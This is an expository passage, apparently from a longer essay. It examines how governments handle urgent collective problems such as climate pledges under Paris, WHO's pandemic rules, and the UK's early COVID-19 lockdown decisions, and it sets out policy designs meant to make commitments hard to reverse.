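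Governments also have options that the students lacked, such as restricting trade, paying poorer countries to take part, or signing a treaty that takes effect only when enough others join. A single threshold with no damage before it is also a poor description of climate change, because most climate damage grows with each fraction of a degree. The success rates therefore do not predict what governments will do, but the experiments are better evidence about which kinds of knowledge make people act.

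### The Paris pledges in 2026

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own emissions target, submits a new one every five years and reports on its progress. It has no legal duty to reach the target, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. A country can also leave, and the United States did so for the second time in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that this withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the reduction in projected warming expected from other pledges.

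The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the goal every year. In October 2026 it concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming, the lower of the two Paris limits. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives the main figures. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as the year before. On the best path still open, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then fall, but emissions would have to drop by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. Governments' pledges, carried out in full, would cut emissions by only 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035.

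Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, puts the 2035 shortfall at 16 billion tonnes a year, even if poorer countries meet the targets they have made conditional on outside help. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

Hurlstone and colleagues see a striking parallel between climate negotiations and laboratory games, in which groups facing an uncertain threshold pledge less than they propose and give less than they pledge. The parallel is only partial, because players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game pledged nearly enough to meet their own target and then broke their pledges, whereas governments have mostly fallen short by pledging too little. According to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), governments' pledges put the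 world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century. UNEP's figure for current policies is 2.8°C, so the gap between pledges and policies is much smaller than the gap between pledges and goals.

Barrett and Dannenberg warned in 2012 that countries might break the pledges they had made for 2020 after the Copenhagen conference. The G20 economies as a group were later on course to do slightly better than those pledges, which were modest. A government that expects other governments and its own voters to check the figures has a reason to promise what it was going to do anyway, whereas a student in an experiment can promise a lot if there is no penalty for breaking the pledge.

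There has been some progress. Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since then. UNEP reports that solar and wind power have expanded faster than the most optimistic forecasts and that climate policies have had measurable effects. Cheaper clean power has probably done more than fear of a threshold, as one would expect from the arithmetic of the expensive chips.

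### What WHO can and cannot require

In health, governments have had binding rules for much longer. The International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005 after China had concealed the early spread of the disease SARS, bound 196 countries when COVID-19 appeared. Under these rules a government that detects an unusual outbreak must answer four questions:

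- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a government must assess whether a health event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread internationally, and whether it is likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. WHO can also follow up unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm or deny them. On the advice of a committee of experts, WHO's director-general can then declare an international emergency and recommend measures.

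Governments may ignore WHO's recommendations, and nobody can fine a country that reports an outbreak late. Auld and colleagues describe WHO as mainly an advisory and scientific body that cannot dictate a global response or control national health agencies. Countries also have a reason to stay silent, because one that raises the alarm loses travel and trade while every other country gains time to prepare. When South African scientists reported the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of governments quickly restricted flights from the region.

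An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former heads of government of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that WHO could probably have declared the Covid-19 emergency about a week before it did, on 30 January 2020. The panel was more critical of governments, most of which waited to see how the outbreak would develop. It regarded February 2020 as a month of lost opportunity to prevent a pandemic, and an earlier alarm would not have been enough if governments did not act on it.

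This is weaker evidence for a central authority than it seems. A body with the power to command governments in February 2020 would have had to use it while scientists still disagreed about how the virus spread, and a wrong order would have applied everywhere. The case for binding powers to collect evidence is stronger. The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice. Governments have since amended the Regulations, and the director-general has been able to declare a higher level of alert, a "pandemic emergency", from September 2025. The amendments did not give WHO a right to enter a country uninvited.

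WHO's members also negotiated a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, and adopted it on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding. The members specified that it gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Countries cannot yet sign it because they have not agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products companies develop from them.

The annex deals with the same incentive that discourages early reporting. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the new system, countries would share samples and genetic data quickly and in return have fair access to vaccines, tests and treatments, which neither Indonesia nor South Africa could count on.

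WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that member states had meant to finish the agreement's annex by May 2026 and now aim for May 2027. In September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, and which laboratories and databases should take part. According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the original text's drafters worried about losing momentum. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador spoke of considerable progress, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Even if the annex passes, the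 treaty will bind only the countries that ratify it, and the United States announced in January 2026 that it had left WHO.

### Whether a centre is needed

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying people who had escaped this kind of dilemma without a government to command them. One case was West Basin, a groundwater reserve under Los Angeles County. By the 1940s its users were pumping much more water than nature replaced, and the sea was seeping in. The cities and companies that wanted to save the basin were also draining it. Some of them sued the others in 1945, and ten years later the users of most of the water agreed to limit their pumping. An official watermaster then reported what each of them took, so everyone could see who was keeping the agreement.

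Ostrom later applied what she had learned to climate change. She recommended polycentric governance, in which many overlapping centres make decisions instead of one. She argued that cities, states and countries need not wait for a global treaty, because cutting emissions often brings local benefits. A city that burns less coal has cleaner air whatever other cities do. In the chip game, if each cheap chip also gave its buyer 6 cents' worth of clean air, the buyer would get back 11 cents for every 10 spent, and selfish players would buy all they could.

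Peters, the political scientist who had called "wicked problem" a fad, used Ostrom's work to question the idea that difficult problems need a central authority. He suspected that scholars had drawn this idea from one case, climate change, where global institutions are weak. Some studies of poverty in developing countries had stressed local action. He thought it would be unfortunate to generalise from climate change to every hard problem. Doing so would also contradict Rittel and Webber's claim that each wicked problem is essentially unique.

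Levin and colleagues expected governments to act at many levels, wherever they had enough authority, even if there were a strong global agreement. Their example was the spread of carbon markets in the European Union and among American states and Canadian provinces.

West Basin had advantages that the atmosphere lacks. Its users were few enough to monitor, none of them could move the basin elsewhere, and a court could enforce what they agreed. If one country taxes its steelworks for their emissions, production may move to a country that doesn't. The local benefit of cleaner air can justify closing a coal plant in a city, but it gives nobody a reason to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, which UNEP thinks will be necessary on a very large scale.

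Where local benefits are too small, countries can sometimes create an incentive without a world government. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stay outside it. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that if a country loses more from such restrictions than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as others do. A similar threat may have helped the tuna, since the fishing nations made their deepest cut, in November 2009, while other governments were considering a ban on international trade in bluefin. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, which gives exporting countries a reason to price carbon themselves. The charge covers only a small part of world emissions, so it is a much weaker incentive than the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

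Pandemics need both approaches. Auld and colleagues note that governments can do more on their own against a disease than against greenhouse gases, because they control their borders. New Zealand kept COVID-19 out for long periods this way, although it could not escape the economic damage. Decentralised action works less well when all countries depend on whichever one is slowest. Smallpox eradication was such a case, yet WHO led it to completion by 1980 without the power to command governments, because every country gained from it and richer ones helped to pay. Early warning is harder because a country that reports an outbreak may lose trade. International rules already require governments to report, and a fund that compensated them for lost trade might produce earlier reports than a stricter rule would.

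## Deciding before the evidence is in: the first months of COVID-19

Even a government that hears of an outbreak promptly has very little time to act. If infections double every three days, waiting a week multiplies them about fivefold. With a doubling time of *d* days, waiting *t* days multiplies infections by 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>.

| Doubling time | After 3 days | After 7 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
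| 3 days | 2 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 5 days | 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| 7 days | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |

At the fastest of these rates, 1,000 infections would reach the whole population of the United Kingdom, 67 million people, in about 48 days, though in practice growth slows before then as people become immune or keep apart. Research rarely moves that fast. Even RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for hospital patients and one of the quickest large trials ever run, took about three months to show, in June 2020, that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives. *Chapter 8* of a British government technical report on the pandemic explains that, in the meantime, almost every available measure had to work by reducing transmission, without drugs or vaccines. A trial of such measures would also have been slow, because deaths from COVID-19 usually occur about three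 weeks after infection.

A government that does not know how dangerous an outbreak is can still compare the harm of acting too early with the harm of acting too late. Suppose a needless week of restrictions does harm *L*, and a week's delay does harm *D* if the outbreak is dangerous. A dangerous outbreak will force the government to impose restrictions anyway, so acting now avoids *D*. If the outbreak is harmless, acting now causes *L*. Acting now is therefore better if the probability of danger is greater than *L* ÷ (*L* + *D*). If delay would do nine times as much harm as a needless week, the government should act when that probability is above 10 per cent. This calculation assumes that the government will lift the restrictions once the evidence shows they are unnecessary, but governments often find it hard to drop a measure they have started.

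### Fixed aims and changeable rules

In 2021, Auld and colleagues, the four scholars who first described super-wicked problems, compared COVID-19 with climate change on each of the four features of such problems.

| Feature | Climate change | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Time is running out | Over years and decades | Over hours and days |
| Central authority is weak or absent | Emissions have the same effect wherever they come from | The disease crosses borders, though governments can close their own |
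| Those seeking a solution also cause the problem | People benefit from a high-carbon economy | People benefit from the contacts that spread the disease |
| Policy discounts the future irrationally | Governments make weak commitments and put them off as the date approaches | Governments make strong commitments in a hurry, and may overlook slower harms |

The direction of good climate policy is well established, so a government can safely make some of its rules hard to reverse. But in a pandemic, the most urgent decisions come when people know least about the disease. Auld and colleagues therefore recommend that governments agree on a policy's objective before a pandemic starts and keep to it, while changing the policy's settings whenever the evidence changes. An objective is what a policy formally aims to achieve, such as saving as many lives as possible. Settings are its specific requirements,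 such as the number of days in quarantine or visitors a household may have.

Objectives have to be precise, because similar-sounding ones can favour different policies. Suppose one policy saves 100 people aged 85, each with five years left to live, and another saves 40 people aged 40, each with 40 years left. The first saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life (1,600 compared with 500). A government that has not already chosen between these objectives must debate them while infections double.

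A government may also leave the choice to its scientists without noticing. Auld and colleagues give the example of Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist who opposed strict quarantines. They attribute her disagreement with other experts to her personal values, chiefly her concern that quarantines would increase inequality. But her group also disagreed with them about the facts. In March 2020 its model allowed for the possibility that half the British population had already caught the virus. Antibody surveys in England that summer found that about 6 per cent had. The surveys settled that dispute, but only months after the government had to act.

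Auld and colleagues want governments to build thermostatic institutions, which keep objectives fixed and change policy settings automatically when conditions change. The idea came from American endangered species law. Once the government lists a species as endangered, a federal agency must produce a plan to keep it viable. When scientists found that logging in old forests threatened a listed species, the agencies had to rewrite the logging rules, and the timber industry could not remove the requirement. An independent central bank works similarly when it raises or lowers interest rates to meet an inflation target.

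A thermostat needs a target temperature, a thermometer and a furnace. Controlling a pandemic in the same way requires a goal, reliable data on infections, and measures that are ready to use. Institutions must also allow for the delay before measures take effect. Suppose a city has 7,000 hospital beds for COVID-19 patients, and restrictions slow the growth in patients only after two weeks. If the number of patients doubles every five days, it will grow sevenfold in those two weeks, so the city must act when it has 1,000 patients. If the number doubles every three days, the city must act at about 275. An institution that waits until the beds are nearly full will act too late.

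In the autumn of 2020 the Canadian province of Ontario introduced colour-coded restrictions linked to its daily infection rates. The infection limits that triggered them were four times higher than its own public health agency had recommended. Auld and colleagues report that the government defended the limits as a balance between health and the economy, and did not cite new findings about the virus. The province had tied its restrictions to infection rates without settling what the restrictions were meant to achieve.

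### Lifts, voluntary advice and test kits

Thailand's early measures included foot-operated lifts, because the first research suggested that the virus spread easily from surfaces. When later research challenged this, the money was already spent and hard to redirect. Auld and colleagues use the case to warn against measures with fixed costs. They contrast these with a work-from-home rule, which a government can cancel overnight. Foot pedals are a minor expense, though, and Thailand had fewer than 100 deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. The case illustrates how a first guess can become hard to reverse, but it does not show that Thailand lost much as a result.

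Sweden is the more serious case. In the spring of 2020 its government relied mostly on advice and kept restaurants open, along with schools for children under 16. By the end of the year its death rate from COVID-19 was about ten times Norway's. Auld and colleagues describe Swedish officials as trapped by their first decision, playing down asymptomatic spread and the value of masks. They cite others who blamed public opinion, politicians' wish to save face and bureaucratic stubbornness.

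Later evidence makes this harder to judge. Sweden did tighten its rules, limiting public gatherings to eight people in November 2020 and passing a new pandemic law in January 2021. Many of its neighbours' COVID-19 deaths came in 2022, after most people could get a vaccine, and by several estimates Sweden's excess mortality over 2020 to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe. Excess mortality compares all deaths with the number expected in normal years, so it does not depend on how doctors recorded the cause. A Swedish government commission concluded in 2022 that relying on voluntary measures had been broadly right, but that Sweden should have acted more strongly in February and March 2020. Sweden's worst error was therefore probably its weak initial response, when the evidence was poorest. Comparing Sweden with the other Nordic countries still favours early restrictions, since their populations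 are similar and far more Swedes died before vaccines arrived.

South Korea had learned from a 2015 outbreak of MERS, which infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government then gave its disease control agency more epidemiologists and more freedom to make policy, and changed the law to allow quick approval of tests in an emergency. In January 2020, when the country had only a handful of COVID-19 cases, officials asked companies to develop tests, and approved the first one early in February.

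The Korean system had the three parts of a thermostat. Its goal was to prevent as many deaths as possible, testing provided the data, and officials could quickly trace contacts and open drive-through test sites. They also moved patients with mild symptoms into public facilities to relieve the hospitals. The government published detailed information on infections so that people would accept frequent changes in the rules. It later gave less detail about infected people's movements, because the published routes had made some patients identifiable. South Korea, with a population of 52 million, had about 900 COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

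Auld and colleagues say only that such institutions correlated with an efficient response, and there were exceptions. New Zealand had very few deaths in 2020 despite having no comparable experience of SARS or MERS. The United States and the United Kingdom both did badly, although an international index published in 2019 had ranked them as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic.

### Britain before the lockdown

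Britain's pandemic plan was for influenza, and it assumed that nobody could stop a new strain from spreading. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, called the first meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) on 22 January 2020. SAGE, a panel of government and outside experts, gives ministers a consensus view of the science but does not make policy (Hallett, 2025). Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, and her report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, covers the decisions of the UK's four governments.

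| Date in 2020 | What was known | What the UK government did |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | The first two cases in the UK, a day after WHO declared an emergency | Isolated the patients and traced their contacts |
| 3 March | A few dozen cases in the UK; a large outbreak in Italy | Published a plan to contain the virus, then delay it |
| 12 March | 590 reported cases and 10 deaths | Asked people with symptoms to stay at home for a week; stopped testing in the community |
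| 13 March | The true number of cases was several times higher than advisers had thought | Imposed no new restrictions |
| 16 March | Modelling suggested about 250,000 deaths under the existing approach | Advised everyone to avoid non-essential contact |
| 20 March | Hospital admissions were rising fast | Closed schools, pubs and restaurants |
| 23 March | Intensive-care patients were doubling every three to four days | Ordered people to stay at home |

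Small numbers were part of the difficulty. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people could not conceive how quickly exponential growth would turn the figures of 12 March into very large ones. If about 1 per cent of infected people die, roughly three weeks after infection, the ten deaths already implied that about 1,000 people had caught the virus by late February. If infections had since doubled every five days, about 18,000 people would have caught it by 12 March, or about 128,000 if they had doubled every three days. Vallance told the public that day that between 5,000 and 10,000 people were probably infected. On 16 March SAGE still thought cases were doubling every five or six days.

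Better data would have helped, and Britain could have had more of it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's (2026) separate report on testing, published in November, found that the country had developed a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked the coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. This left policymakers with little information about transmission. The BBC's *Between emergencies, you have to kind of elbow your way in* reports that the government relied on eight public laboratories at first. Within a month of its first death, South Korea was testing three times as many people as the UK.

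British officials framed the epidemic as a single wave that they could flatten so that hospitals would cope. SAGE's members agreed on 13 March that suppressing the virus completely would cause a second peak later. Given this framing, the natural question for advisers was when to introduce each measure, and acting too early looked like a mistake. Early action would have looked sensible if they had asked, for example, how to keep infections low until a vaccine arrived. Modellers at Imperial College London set out that approach in the report that ministers received around 16 March.

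The fear of acting too early drew on the idea of "behavioural fatigue", that people would tire of restrictions and stop obeying them just as the epidemic peaked. Pagel recalls in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic* that hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter questioning the evidence for it. *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'* (Wood, 2020) reports that Robert West, who sat on the government's behavioural science panel, said the idea did not exist in his field. Hallett found that advice on behaviour came from several teams and that nobody was clearly accountable for this claim. But this fear cannot explain the whole delay, because SAGE did not recommend a lockdown until a week or less before it began, as Pagel points out.

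Advisers had other reasons for caution. The BBC reported the Inquiry's findings that containment had failed by 12 March and that scientists had not urged a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. Whitty had not wanted Britain to be the first country to give up containment, and preferred to wait until WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry called this the wrong approach. Policymakers also had evidence from Italy, which locked down the whole country on 9 March and passed 1,000 deaths on 12 March. Nobody could prove that Britain would follow the same course, since every wicked problem is, as Rittel and Webber argue, essentially unique. But Italy was about as good a comparison as policymakers get, because it was a nearby country with a similar age structure, facing the same respiratory virus.

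Ministers often said they were "following the science". The philosopher Stephen Rainey, who considers pandemics wicked problems, thinks the phrase raises the questions of which science to follow and how far. SAGE could estimate how many people would die under a given policy, but only ministers could decide how many deaths to accept to keep schools and businesses open. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* praises the quality of SAGE's advice, but adds that the government made it less effective by failing to state its objectives clearly. Vallance told Hallett that ministers' questions improved after the government simplified its committees in May.

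### What an earlier lockdown would have done

Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced the lockdown on 23 March, and 27 million people watched him on television, according to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and that about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July. It rejected the argument that the government was wrong to impose a lockdown at all, but found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory restrictions of 16 March had come sooner.

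The figure of 23,000 came from a model by Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London. They estimated that locking down a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the second number. The earlier lockdown could therefore have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. The Inquiry's executive summary gave no range and said that modelling had "established" the result.

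In February 2026 the statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, warned in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this wording overstated the certainty of the estimate. It had also checked with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist who gave the Inquiry this evidence, what the model had compared. The model's alternative scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, but the summary attributed the whole effect to the lockdown. Moving only the lockdown would have saved fewer lives. The Inquiry's secretary accepted in a letter, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definitive. He defended the conclusion, saying it rested on all the evidence Hallett had received, and noted that the published paper had not made the comparison clear. Other academics, quoted in GB News' *Covid inquiry under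 fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, argued that such models cannot prove what would have happened.

Their objection applies to every estimate of what would have happened under a different policy, so it is a reason to check how much the estimate depends on the model's assumptions. Here it depends on them a good deal. Knock and colleagues found that only the national lockdown consistently reduced infections. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that fatal infections had probably begun to fall before 23 March. If Wood is right, the voluntary measures caused much of the fall and the legal order mattered less. Both results still support acting sooner, since voluntary measures on 9 March would have started when far fewer people were infected.

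The arithmetic of doubling is a poor guide to how many deaths earlier action would have prevented. If infections had grown fivefold in the week of delay, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 80 per cent of the deaths, whereas a reduction of 48 per cent corresponds to roughly one doubling. Part of the gap probably arose because people kept apart before the government told them to, and because outbreaks in care homes continued after the lockdown began.

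By September 2020 Britain had mass testing, regular infection surveys and the experience of the first wave, so missing evidence cannot explain the government's response. SAGE advised a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but the government chose weaker measures in England and then imposed a second national lockdown on 5 November. The Inquiry found that an earlier circuit breaker might have shortened or prevented that lockdown. Scotland used strict local measures that autumn, and its cases grew more slowly. The government's problem in September was closer to the irrational discounting of the future than to a lack of time for research.

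### Calling it a crisis

The British leadership scholar Keith Grint offered a way to think about how governments choose their methods in an emergency. In *Problems, problems, problems* (2005), he added critical problems to Rittel and Webber's tame and wicked ones. A critical problem, such as a heart attack or a train crash, leaves almost no time and seems to have an obvious answer, so people expect someone to take command and give orders. A tame problem, such as planned surgery, calls for a manager who applies a known procedure. Nobody has the answer to a wicked problem, so a leader has to ask questions and persuade people to work on it together.

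Grint mainly argued that these labels are partly persuasion. Leaders describe a situation in a way that makes their preferred kind of authority seem legitimate, so a leader who wants to give orders has a reason to call a problem critical. Leaders find it harder to admit that a problem is wicked, because voters tend to mistake uncertainty for weakness.

Some governments in 2020 behaved as Grint would expect. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said on 16 March that France was at war, and Johnson said the next day that his government must act like a wartime one. Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the government rule by decree with no end date, but repealed it in June. The UK Inquiry later recommended time limits on emergency powers and regular reports on their use.

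The British delay fits Grint's account less well. Until mid-March ministers treated COVID-19 as a tame problem, to be managed with a plan written for influenza, and they were slow to claim extra powers. The label was also not entirely theirs to choose, since infections that double every few days are urgent whatever a prime minister calls them. COVID-19 also involved deep disagreement about what to do, which Grint's critical problems do not. His categories apply better to parts of the response than to the whole. Expanding the laboratories was a tame problem. The decision to restrict contact in mid-March was close to critical, and the "Stay At Home" campaign got high compliance, although it also discouraged some people from seeking medical treatment. How and when to reopen was a wicked problem, and none of the UK's four governments had a strategy for it when they locked down.

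### What haste can hide

Auld and colleagues warn that governments acting fast under pressure may attend only to the most visible harm and neglect slower ones. They compare this to a "moral panic", such as the alarm over a few child abductions in the 1980s that led parents to supervise a generation of children too closely. They suspect something similar happened when governments closed schools for long periods to prevent infections, without giving equal weight to indirect harms such as domestic violence and suicide among young people.

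Some of these harms were real and lasting. By April 2020 schools had closed for about nine-tenths of the world's pupils. In the Netherlands, where closures lasted only eight weeks and most homes had good internet connections, Engzell and colleagues compared pupils' test results with those of earlier years. Pupils had lost about a fifth of a school year's learning, which suggests they learned little or nothing at home. Children of less educated parents lost up to 60 per cent more than others. Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and put the average loss at about a third of a school year's learning, with little sign that pupils had caught up by 2022.

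Other predictions were wrong or are harder to confirm. A study of 21 countries found no general rise in suicides in the first months of the pandemic. Sweden kept its primary schools open, and researchers there found no loss in younger pupils' reading. But the maths and reading scores of Swedish 15-year-olds fell by more than the international average between 2018 and 2022, so school closures were not the only cause of falling scores, and the pandemic may not have been the only cause either.

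Sweden also provided good evidence on the effects of closing schools. In March 2020 it moved upper secondary pupils to remote teaching but kept lower secondary schools open. Vlachos and colleagues found that parents of children in open schools were only slightly more likely to catch the virus than parents of those taught remotely, while teachers in open schools were about twice as likely to catch it as those teaching remotely. Closing schools therefore protected teachers far more than families, and there were other ways to protect teachers, such as smaller groups or remote work for the most vulnerable.

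None of this was known in March 2020. Influenza was the usual model for a new respiratory virus, and children spread influenza readily. Closing schools for a few weeks was a reasonable guess, and easy to reverse. Governments that kept them closed are easier to criticise, because evidence arrived quickly. Denmark reopened its schools for younger children in mid-April and infections kept falling. England let pubs reopen on 4 July, but most pupils did not return until September.

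## Discounting the future, and policies designed to be hard to reverse

When governments closed schools in March 2020, they accepted large losses at once to prevent deaths they expected within weeks. Cutting emissions also costs money up front, but most of the benefit arrives decades later, so governments tend to put it off. To counter this irrational discounting of the future, Levin and colleagues propose designing policies that later governments will find hard to reverse.

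### Why a plan looks worse on the day

Present bias means giving immediate costs and benefits extra weight. Suppose a government can spend 10 on cutting emissions and gain 15 a year later, and it multiplies all future costs and benefits by 0.6. In 2026 it considers acting in 2027. Both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so the plan is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = +3, and the government adopts it. In 2027 the cost is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit counts for only 9, so acting is worth −10 + 9 = −1. Acting in 2028 still looks worth +3, so the government announces a new date. It can do this every year while sincerely believing that action is worthwhile. Even if each year of delay added 6 to the eventual damage, the government would count only 3.6 of it and would still postpone, because waiting would be worth 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 and acting immediately −1.

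Impatience alone does not have this effect. A government that multiplied values by 0.6 for every year of waiting would value the plan at 0.6 × (−10) + 0.36 × 15 = −0.6 in 2026 and at −1 in 2027. It would reject the plan both times, so it would not make a promise and then break it.

A government that knows it has present bias can bind itself in advance. In 2027 it values postponing at +3 and acting at −1, so an immediate penalty of more than 4 for postponing would make it act. Levin and colleagues give the example of a reformed smoker who pays someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, when she expects the craving to be too strong.

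Levin and colleagues borrow the example of the smoker from behavioural economics but define irrationality differently. They call climate policy irrational when it ignores what scientists say is necessary to prevent dangerous warming, and in 2012 they thought almost every country's policy was irrational by this definition. The definition avoids economists' long argument about the correct discount rate. But it works only if science can set the goal, and science alone could not settle the choice between 1.5 and 2 degrees. A government that cares little about people living in 2100 may be selfish without being wrong about the science.

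Whether the remedy can work also depends on the cause of the delay. A government that wants to act but keeps putting it off has a reason to bind itself, while one that hopes other countries will cut emissions instead does not. In a democracy, the people who make a commitment may also not be the people who later want to escape it. The smoker on Thursday is the same person who paid on Monday, but a new parliament may have won its election by opposing the policy.

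### How a small policy can grow

Policy analysts usually compare instruments, such as a carbon tax and a market in emission permits, by estimating how well each would meet a goal such as efficiency. Levin and colleagues instead propose "applied forward reasoning", in which the analyst starts from the outcome the problem requires and works out how each policy might change the politics of later decisions.

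This relies on path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to make later departures from it costlier or less likely. Levin and colleagues put three diagnostic questions to policymakers in 2012, and later added a fourth:

- What would make the policy hard to reverse immediately?
- What would entrench support for it over time?
- What would expand the population that supports it?

They consider it essential that support for a policy grows, both among the people it first covers and beyond them. Making a policy hard to reverse from the start is useful mainly because it gives that support time to develop. They identify four processes that can help, and illustrate them with the QWERTY keyboard, which survived even though some people thought a rival layout was more efficient.

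| Process | How it works | What it helps with | In the case of the keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Reversing the choice is costly from the start | Immediate durability | Manufacturers had paid for their factories |
| Self-reinforcement | The cost of reversing the choice rises over time | Entrenching support | Typists had learned the layout |
| Increasing returns | The benefit of keeping the choice rises over time | Entrenching and expanding support | A growing market made the machines more profitable |
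| Positive feedback | Newcomers join, which strengthens the original supporters' reasons to stay | Entrenching and expanding support | New companies made the same keyboard |

American health insurance is the best-documented case in Levin and colleagues' work. In the 1930s the authorities exempted prepaid hospital plans from tax. Membership of the Blue Cross plans grew from 600,000 in 1937 to more than 15 million in 1945. Employers, hospitals and doctors learned to run the private system, colleges trained people to work in it, and workers without cover asked for the same benefit. Each group then had a reason to resist a public system. Nobody had planned this. Levin and colleagues admit that path dependence usually happens by accident and is as likely to make a super-wicked problem worse as to solve it.

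Levin and colleagues saw British Columbia's carbon tax as a more deliberate attempt to make a policy hard to reverse. The province introduced it in 2008 at $10 a tonne, rising by $5 a year. The government returned the money through tax cuts, which pleased its business supporters, and shared some revenue with towns and school boards that had promised to become carbon neutral. Levin and colleagues expected these groups to defend the tax. It lasted nearly 17 years and survived a change of government in 2017, although the incoming party had once campaigned against it. But the new government stopped returning all the revenue through tax cuts, and the tax became unpopular as it rose to $80 a tonne. In April 2025 the same party abolished it for consumers, when the national government dropped its own consumer carbon charge. Support for the tax therefore did not keep growing in the way the theory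 requires.

### One large law or many steps

Lazarus, the legal scholar, wanted to protect a single comprehensive statute. In 2009 he recommended precommitment strategies, which make it harder for later politicians to change a law. They were deliberately asymmetric, so that Congress or an agency could tighten limits on emissions easily but would have difficulty relaxing them. In Lazarus's later summary, the proposals included:

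- spending the revenue from the law on groups that would then defend it;
- paying regulators out of fees, as the Federal Reserve pays for itself, so that hostile congressional committees could not cut their budgets;
- giving senior officials long terms that overlap several presidencies;
- writing strict limits that take effect automatically if an agency fails to act;
- leaving states free to adopt tougher rules.

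Nichols (2010), a California air regulator, wrote in *Comment on Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change* that the Clean Air Act of 1970 and its amendments already contained several such devices, so Congress had a tested framework to build on.

Levin and colleagues doubted that a single large law could work. If it demands that everyone change at once, it will either fail to win enough support or cause such a shock that people resist it after it passes. They preferred "progressive incremental" policies, meaning small steps that accumulate. They also warned that a large change may not last, since a new government often reverses its predecessor's biggest measures.

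### What Lazarus got wrong

Lazarus wrote in 2020 that his 2009 article had rested on a wrong premise, that Congress would pass a climate law. An early draft had predicted a celebration at the White House. The House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. John McCain, a Republican senator who had championed climate bills for years, withdrew his support when a climate sceptic challenged him for his seat. Another Republican senator, Lindsey Graham, negotiated for months and then gave up under attack from activists. Opponents told voters that energy prices would soar for the sake of uncertain benefits to other people.

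Precommitment strategies could not save the bill, because they protect a law only after it has passed. Lazarus had expected opponents to lose the vote and then obstruct enforcement, but they used the same mismatch between present costs and distant benefits to stop the bill.

President Obama then turned to rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could issue under existing law. Lazarus had neglected these because he assumed that the next president could easily reverse them. By 2020 Lazarus thought many were harder to undo than he had expected. An agency that repeals a rule has to justify the change in court, and for its rule on existing power plants, the Clean Power Plan, the EPA had answered 4.3 million public comments. Companies that have paid to comply also lose interest in repeal, partly because repeal would help competitors that have not paid. When the first Trump administration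 planned to relax limits on mercury from power plants, an industry representative replied, "Let sleeping dogs lie." Judges blocked several other reversals, including one on oil drilling in the Arctic.

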